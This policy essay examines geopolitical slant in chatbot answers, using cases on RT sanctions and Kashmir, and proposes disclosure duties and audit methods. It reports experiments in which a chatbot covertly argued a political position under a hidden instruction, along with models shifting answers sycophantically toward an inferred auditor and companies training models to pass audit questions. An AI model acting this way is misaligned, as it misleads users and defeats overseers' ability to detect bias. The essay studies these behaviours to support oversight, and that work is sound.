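The article doesn't mention chatbots. When the ban took effect, the European Commission told Google that it covered search results, including links and the short extracts under them. By that reading, a chatbot that links to an RT article for a user in Paris, or reproduces a long passage, takes a real legal risk. A sentence reporting that RT had made a claim looks safer, since the Commission also accepted that other media could refer to the banned outlets' reports to inform their readers. A paraphrase without a link falls in between. A deployer could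 therefore lower its legal risk by removing the citation and keeping the claim, which would leave the user worse informed.

The ban applies to specific outlets, not to everything the Russian state publishes, so a chatbot is allowed to cite the foreign ministry's website for Moscow's position on Crimea. A copy of an RT article on another site, like the one on an Azerbaijani site that ISD found in a ChatGPT answer, is still RT's content, but the software may not identify it as such.

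### One company, three answers on Kashmir

India and Pakistan have both claimed Kashmir since 1947. Each controls part of it, and China controls another part. Suppose an American company runs a chatbot that gives users in India only the Indian position, that the whole territory belongs to India, and tells users in Pakistan only that India is illegally occupying Kashmir. Users everywhere else get both claims and a description of who controls each part.

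Local law gives the company a reason to do this. Besides its rules on maps, India has a 1961 criminal law that punishes statements questioning its frontiers in a way likely to harm its security. Pakistan also penalizes unofficial maps. Neither law obviously forbids a chatbot from reporting that the other country has a claim, so the company has probably gone further than it needed to.

| Rules | Are three different answers lawful? | What must the company disclose? | What is left uncovered? |
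|---|---|---|---|
| US purchasing rules | Yes, unless the version an agency buys breaks the two principles | Documents and bias tests, to the agency | All private users |
| FTC Act, as the proposal reads it | Yes | Deliberate steering that conflicts with its marketing | Slant that nobody intended or denied |
| EU AI Act | Yes | That the chatbot is an AI system, and a summary of training content | The slant itself |
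| Digital Services Act | Yes, but a designated service must reduce serious risks | Reports on its risks and audits | Services without a designation |
| EU sanctions on Russian outlets | Yes | Nothing | Indian and Pakistani state media |

Under American law, the company's liability depends more on its marketing than on the chatbot's answers. If it advertises only that the chatbot is helpful, the FTC has a weak case. If it has made a promise like OpenAI's, to mark each omission that local law requires, and then leaves out Pakistan's claim without a notice, the promise is specific and false. Motive is no defence under the proposal, so obeying Indian law would not excuse the missing notice.

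It is less clear whom the FTC would protect. Section 5 can protect foreign customers if important parts of the conduct take place in the United States, and training the Indian version in California might count. In practice the Commission is more likely to protect Americans. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws could breach Section 5. If the company selects the Indian answer by language instead of location, a Hindi speaker in New Jersey will get it too, and the Commission would find that case easiest to bring.

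European law does not protect the users in Delhi and Lahore, but it would apply to the same mistake if the user were in the EU. If a user in Berlin asks in Urdu and gets the Pakistani answer, a designated service would have reason to include the problem in its risk assessment. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, which resemble Section 5, also prohibit misleading omissions, but only those likely to change a consumer's decision about a product.

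None of these rules clearly covers a model that answers differently in Hindi and Urdu because of its training text. The FTC's theory doesn't apply because nobody steered the model, and the difference is probably too small to count as a systemic risk. But Section 5 could apply if the company advertises consistent answers, because deception doesn't require intent and the FTC expects companies to have evidence for their claims. A start-up that rents a model and calls its product neutral without testing it is taking a legal risk, even if the slant came from the model's developer.

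### Rules against slant and rules that impose it

In June 2026 the US government proposed a contract clause, quoted by Szóka and colleagues, that would require an AI supplier's model to prioritise "historical accuracy" and be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". China's Interim Measures also call for accurate answers. Officials in New Delhi or Islamabad could use the American wording unchanged to demand their own account of Kashmir, since each government considers its account the accurate one.

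The two kinds of rule differ mostly in how a company can comply. Under a rule against hidden slant, it can keep a one-sided answer if it discloses the slant. A Chinese service can't make a prohibited answer about Taiwanese independence legal by adding a label. The FTC's proposal is, at least on paper, a rule against hidden slant. The executive order is too, because it exempts judgments that users can readily see. The proposed contract clause, as quoted, prohibits deliberate "partisan or ideological judgments" without that exemption, so it is closer to a rule about content.

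A second sign is whether the rule would stay the same if the parties were swapped. A duty to disclose any change made at a government's request applies equally to requests from India, Pakistan and the United States. The executive order instead lists disfavored ideas, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and the FTC's examples of distortion also come from one side of American politics. The joint commenters warn that a later Commission could use the same powers against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

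What an official has to prove also matters. A company's own files can show that it wrote one instruction for India and another for Pakistan. But deciding whether an answer harms "the nation's image", in the words of the Chinese measures, depends on an official's opinion, and so would deciding whether a model had failed to seek the truth about Kashmir.

The EU's ban on RT is deliberately one-sided. It names Russian outlets and applies to their true reports as well as their false ones, and labelling the reports is not enough to comply. That may be justified in wartime, but a deployer that follows the ban should not describe the result as neutral.

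## Which disclosure and monitoring would be appropriate

Most geopolitical slant breaks no law, so the case for asking more of companies depends on how much harm slanted answers do and whether users can protect themselves. Roughly 25% of American adults use chatbots every day, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), and users can't see the training text, ratings or instructions behind an answer. This matters mainly because slanted answers can change what people think.

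### How far chatbots move opinions

Chatbots are good at persuading people when instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants discussed British political issues with models that had to argue for a set position. A conversation with GPT-4o moved their opinions 41% more than a fixed message written by AI, and one with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that such conversations also made people over 10 percentage points more likely to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament.

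In these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation and chose its subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users talk about whatever they like. They built a chatbot app and let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups had an unmodified chatbot, but the third finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

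The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, though the smaller is not distinguishable from zero.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even among users who did receive its arguments, views shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing mention seems to persuade far less than a sustained argument.

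Neither result transfers directly to answers about Crimea. The chatbot in the experiment had to bring up basic income itself, while a model's slant on Crimea would appear in answers to users who had asked about it. But a paragraph about a border is less persuasive than a sustained attempt to change someone's mind, and few people ask about such topics. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations on the app, so the effect on the average user is probably small. Nobody has measured the effect on people who ask about a distant dispute before they have formed an opinion, and they may be the easiest to influence.

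This evidence is too weak to justify fining a company for a slanted answer, but strong enough to justify inexpensive measures that reveal slant. Velez and colleagues also warn that a determined company could achieve more than they did, because they changed only the system prompt and told the chatbot to be discreet. Post-training a model to persuade, or giving it biased search sources, might have larger effects.

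### Users can choose, and oversight can go wrong

One objection to any new duty is that people who dislike a chatbot's politics can use another one. The basic-income experiment gives this some support. Compared with users of the unmodified chatbot, users of the steered one rated it as slightly more biased and said they were less inclined to keep using it, the latter by about 0.11 standard deviations. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages, so the only commercial penalty so far was their stated reluctance to keep using it.

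Choosing well also requires information that users don't have. As *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) points out, a model can lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights, and Google's Bard refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian that it answered in English. Someone who picks a chatbot for its balanced answers on taxes learns nothing about how it answers questions on Kashmir, and only a user who reads both Hindi and Urdu could compare its answers in those languages.

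Knowing a model's nationality doesn't seem to help either. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), conversations with a model changed people's attitudes by 0.59 standard deviations on average, whether they thought the model was American or Chinese. How objective the model seemed mattered more. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which partisan models changed people's opinions and budget choices, and recognising the bias did little to protect them.

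More specific warnings do work. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) covers 2,144 Americans, some of whom read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, even though it was truthfully arguing for positions on which most academic economists agree. A label that makes users distrust everything a chatbot tells them about China could likewise make them less receptive to accurate information.

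The second objection, that oversight invites political control, is stronger. A government with the power to demand neutrality can also define it, as China's test questions for chatbots show. The danger is much smaller when a company only has to disclose facts, such as which instruction it wrote or which ministry contacted it. This is a good reason to start with disclosure and to keep governments from grading answers.

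### Who can know, and who can fix it

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, can help divide responsibility between companies. They are not binding, but many large companies have accepted them. They distinguish harm that a company causes or contributes to from harm linked to it only through a business relationship, such as one with a supplier or customer. Under Principle 19, a company's response should also depend on its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the other party does.

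For chatbots, this means asking what each company could have found out and changed:

| Source of the slant | What the developer can do | What a deployer renting the model can do | What neither can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Measure how much state-coordinated text it contains, and remove or outweigh some of it | Test the finished model, or choose another | Recover what people would have written without censorship |
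| Post-training | Compare the base model with the assistant, and change the examples or raters | Test the model and report problems | Reliably trace one answer to particular ratings |
| System prompt and filters | Disclose any hidden instructions of its own | Change them within hours | |
| Web search | Improve how the model attributes claims | Choose, rank and label sources | Find independent reporting that nobody has done |
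| Local law | Challenge it, disclose it or leave the market | The same | Change the law |

Suppose a start-up rents a model for a Mandarin homework app, and the model slants towards Beijing. The start-up did not cause the slant and can't retrain the model, but before launch it can ask the model the same 100 questions in Mandarin and English, send the results to the developer and switch suppliers if nothing improves. If it skips the test and advertises neutral answers, it is responsible for that failure. The developer shouldn't be held responsible for a line about Taiwan that the start-up wrote into its system prompt. If the developer trains a version to favour a political position because a government client wants it, the developer and the client have both chosen the result.

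Under Principle 23, companies should look for ways to honour human rights even when national law conflicts with them. The Oversight Board applies both principles to developers. The Board believes developers should address restrictions that their models carry into clients' products, and help clients understand when government pressure has affected the models' answers.

The Guiding Principles apply more clearly to some kinds of political bias than to others. A model that refuses to help with lawful criticism of a king affects freedom of expression, and international human rights law protects political speech especially strongly. It is harder to argue that a chatbot violates anyone's rights by assigning Ceuta to the wrong country, although the right to seek and receive information comes close to covering this case. The principles therefore support disclosing state pressure more strongly than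 they support a general duty of neutrality.

### Five duties and how companies could evade them

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to the finished product, and a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. Meta, Google and X already publish some information on requests to remove content, so the cost of such reporting is known and manageable. The benefit could be large, because these records are one of the few ways to tell whether a restriction was deliberate.

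The easiest way around a duty to disclose government requests is to avoid anything that looks like one. A minister can complain by phone, an investor can mention a concern, or a company can guess what a government wants. A government that is a customer can also put its political line into the contract. In China the restrictions are standing law, so a company could truthfully report that it received no requests. A useful report would therefore include informal pressure, contract terms about political content, and the general rules the company applies, listed by country. Where the law forbids disclosing an order, a company could at least state that its report is incomplete.

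**Telling users** when a law or policy shaped an answer is the duty that benefits them most directly, because they then know to look elsewhere. The Board wants the notice to name the country and the restriction, and to cover company policy and informal pressure as well as law. OpenAI has promised something similar for content it omits for legal reasons. Meta set a precedent in social media in 2024, when it began telling users if it had removed a post because of a government request, after the Board recommended it.

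Disclosing legal restrictions is harder for chatbots than for social media, because the company often doesn't know why its model refused. The model's own explanation may cite a policy that doesn't exist or a law that played no part. The notice should therefore come from the software that applied the restriction. This works for a filter or a country-specific prompt, but not for a restriction the model absorbed in training, so companies have a good reason to keep legally required restrictions out of the model's weights. A separate filter also lets a company restrict an answer only in the country whose law prohibits it, as social media companies do with posts. A company could still evade the duty to disclose by attaching a vague notice to every political answer, because users would soon ignore it.

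**Publishing system prompts** takes almost no effort, since the text already exists. It would have exposed the instruction that made Grok talk about South Africa, and it would expose a covert campaign like the one Velez and colleagues simulated with one undisclosed change to the chatbot's instructions. Some start-ups would object that their prompt is most of their product. They could publish only the parts that deal with politics, countries, sources and refusals, though outsiders would then have to trust their selection.

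A company can publish late, as xAI did, or leave out the version for one country. Automatic publication with a date and a list of countries would make both harder. A company can evade the duty more seriously by moving the instruction into post-training, where there is no text to publish. This takes longer and costs more, so the duty to publish would still prevent quick and cheap manipulation, but other requirements are needed too.

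**Documenting training sources** would help explain why a model is slanted. Waight and colleagues could measure state-coordinated text directly in the public dataset CulturaX, but not in the training data of commercial models. Developers resist publishing their sources because competitors would learn from them and copyright owners might sue. Even a published list of websites would miss most of the state-coordinated text.

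A better duty would be to run the same comparison privately and publish only the share of documents in each language that match known state-coordinated media. This would reveal little about the rest of the data. In CulturaX, 1.64% of the Chinese documents match, which gives a first benchmark. A developer could cheat by removing only the articles in the published collections, so whoever runs the comparison should keep some articles unpublished.

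The developer's last duty is to **pass test results to deployers**. The Board recommends standard documentation, such as the model cards that many developers already publish. A bank or school that rents a model rarely has the staff to test it in 20 languages, while the developer can test once for all its customers. The obvious way for a developer to evade this duty is to choose a flattering test, such as one that measures balance between American parties when the buyer is a newspaper in Nairobi. The documentation should therefore give results by language and by dispute, name the exact model version, and include enough questions for the deployer to rerun the test with its own system prompt and search.

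These duties shouldn't fall equally on everyone. A developer whose model runs inside thousands of products has the resources for all five. A small deployer would only need to publish its political instructions, tell users which restrictions it added, and pass on what the developer told it.

### Designing an audit

Companies can disclose only what they know and are willing to admit, so only testing can find a slant that nobody intended. Velez and colleagues argue that covert steering has to show up in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders who keep asking the same questions could notice when the answers become more political.

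An audit of territorial disputes would put each question in the languages of all claimants, in English, and in the language of a country with no stake. The versions of each question should differ in only one respect. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) describes a method for election questions that works the same way. Its 100 prompts, half about the EU election and half about the American one, were translated automatically into nine languages and checked by native speakers. For Kashmir or Crimea, a native speaker from each side should approve the wording, because place names are part of the dispute.

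Auditors should also vary who seems to be asking the questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) finds that models adapt their answers to whoever they infer is asking. A test with a single prompt therefore mixes the model's own lean with sycophancy toward a presumed researcher. An auditor could ask about Kashmir without any introduction, then as a student in Delhi, then as a student in Lahore, and report how much the answers change.

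Unbalanced questions can also distort a score. The Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire, has 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones, according to the same paper, so a model that tends to agree with statements looks more right-wing than it is. An audit in which China is a claimant in most of the disputes would have a similar problem. Auditors should also keep the results for each dispute separate, because a model that favours India on Kashmir and Pakistan on water rights could appear perfectly balanced on average.

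The auditor has to test the consumer product as well as the developer interface, since only the product includes the company's prompt, search and filters. If the product's answers are slanted and the interface's aren't, the cause is probably something the deployer added. Testing the product requires people to use it. CyberScoop reports that States United, an American nonprofit, collected nearly 1,000 answers from the free version of ChatGPT and from Google's AI search through users in six states, in 2025 and again in 2026. For Google, it compared the answers given in private browsing with those given to accounts that had a history of visiting election-sceptical websites. An audit of answers about Kashmir could use volunteers in Delhi, Lahore and London in the same way.

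Some of the test questions must stay secret, or companies could train their models to pass. But the public cannot check secret questions and has to trust the auditor. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and half of the questions at once, and release the rest when new ones replace them. The auditor should repeat the test after every announced update, and also at random times, because companies often change models without notice. Keeping some questions the same each time makes the results comparable. A large gap between scores on public and secret questions would suggest that a company has trained for the test.

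### How many questions are enough

Euronews reported in February 2026 that Policy Genome had asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian disinformation in an audit. Changing one answer out of seven moves a chatbot's score by 14 percentage points. A test this small can find a bad answer, but it can't rank the chatbots or show that one has improved.

The number needed depends on the gap the auditor wants to detect. Suppose a model refuses a share p₁ of questions about one group of countries and p₂ about another. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent questions for each group is then about

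n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The Oversight Board found refusal rates of 34% and 14%. To detect a gap that size, an auditor needs 7.85 × (0.224 + 0.120) / 0.04, or about 68 questions per group. If a company updates its model and the 34% falls to 19%, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.154 + 0.120) / 0.0025, or about 860 per group, to tell 19% from 14%. Detecting a gap a quarter the size takes almost 13 times as many questions, so a small audit that finds no gap after an update is weak evidence that the company has fixed it.

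The answers the Board collected were not all independent. It sent each model 200 requests for flyers and limericks per group of countries, made up of 40 different requests repeated five times each. If repeated answers have a correlation of 0.8, every five count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent answers, so the 200 count as about 48. Even those 48 are not fully independent, because they share two templates and five countries. Adding templates and countries would have provided much more information than adding repetitions.

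Auditors also need fewer questions if they pair ones that are identical except for the country. Many of the paired answers will match, and only the mismatches help measure a gap. If a model refuses both questions in 10% of pairs, only the first in 9% and only the second in 4%, the refusal rates are again 19% and 14%. But about 410 pairs are enough to tell them apart, roughly half as many as with unrelated questions. Auditors who test many disputes also need a stricter threshold, because with 40 disputes and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, they should expect two false alarms from a model with no slant.

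### Who should do the auditing

| Auditor | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Low, since it chooses the tests and pays for bad results | Full, including training text and unreleased models |
| A government | Low in disputes to which it is a party | Can compel access where the law allows |
| Universities | Fairly high, though researchers may have ties to the industry | Developer interfaces and open-weight models |
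| Civil society | Depends on its mission, funders and products | Consumer products, often through local volunteers |

University researchers are less independent of the AI industry than they may look. Waight and colleagues disclose that two of the seven researchers have financial interests in AI-related companies, and that one accepted a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* had accepted the paper. These ties don't discredit results that are unflattering to the industry, and disclosing them lets readers judge for themselves. But AI companies want to hire the people who can audit models well.

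Outside auditors can also produce numbers that are hard to use. Forum AI asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions on subjects including foreign affairs. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have been due to bias or sources alone. A deployer can't tell from the combined figure whether the chatbots were slanted or just cited weak websites.

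Greene and Shapiro's automated test for Kremlin propaganda shows that a university group can test language models at scale. The test is reproducible and fast enough to follow a changing news story. They used the same approach with the University of Pennsylvania to test answers about voting in the 2026 American election, and every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. They are now working with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence operations, to check how often chatbots echoed the Chinese Communist Party's line during Taiwan's election.

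The partnership with Doublethink Lab combines a tested method with people who know which local stories are false. Like the Kremlin test, though, it tests for slant in only one direction. The software could just as easily generate questions from Taiwanese, Ukrainian or American government statements. A fair audit would use statements from all parties to a dispute and publish the results together.

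Since no type of auditor has both independence and full access, different types have to work together. A law can give approved researchers access to the companies, as the EU's Digital Services Act already does for the largest platforms. Universities and civil society groups from several claimant countries can then run the same tests. Governments would enforce the access but take no part in the scoring. Greene and Shapiro want businesses to pay for more of this work, which would cost a tiny fraction of what they spend on AI. To keep companies from choosing lenient auditors, the money could go through an irrevocable trust with its own trustees, like the one Meta uses to fund the Oversight Board.

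### Someone has to choose the reference point

The hardest objection to audits is that they need a standard for what counts as a correct or balanced answer, and whoever sets that standard gains the power the audit was meant to limit. Comparing a model's answers with each other doesn't solve this problem, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

One response is to take the reference from a process that no single authority controls. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public receives balanced information and discusses an issue before giving an opinion. It compares how such polls had changed opinions on 65 policy questions with how conversations with six models changed them. The models had strikingly similar effects. Deliberative polls are a sensible standard for a country's internal debates. For Kashmir, however, someone would have to decide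 how many Indians, Pakistanis and Kashmiris to include and who writes the balanced information, and those decisions would raise most of the original dispute again.

Another response is to score the same answers under several standards and publish all the scores. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) does this for elections, testing results against an even split and against external benchmarks. For territorial disputes, the scores could cover consistency across languages, agreement with international bodies, balance between claimants and factual accuracy. These standards often conflict. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from every claimant, the answers became more consistent but less accurate. In Greene and Shapiro's test, each of the three measures had a different winner. Combining them into a single score would have hidden this and let whoever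 set the weights determine the winner.

The alternative is to certify models as neutral under one official standard. A school choosing a chatbot could use a certificate much more easily than four columns of scores, and companies would have a clear target. But if every company trains its models for the same certificate, all users will get the certifier's view of a disputed border. India and Pakistan would probably each issue their own certificate, and a company could hold both by giving different answers in each country. A certificate would also lend authority to any bias the test missed.

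If auditors publish several scores, companies will advertise the best one, most people won't read the others, and somebody must still choose the standards and the disputes. Auditors can reduce the first problem by requiring companies to quote all the scores or none. They can address the last by inviting each side of a dispute to propose questions and stating who proposed which. The choices remain political, but a critic in Islamabad can see them, object to them and recalculate the result. That makes publishing several scores the better option for judging answers.

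Certificates are more useful for promises that an auditor can check without taking a side in a geopolitical dispute. For example, an auditor could certify that a company published every system prompt it used over the past six months, or that users in Delhi and Lahore received the same answers to 400 questions about Kashmir.
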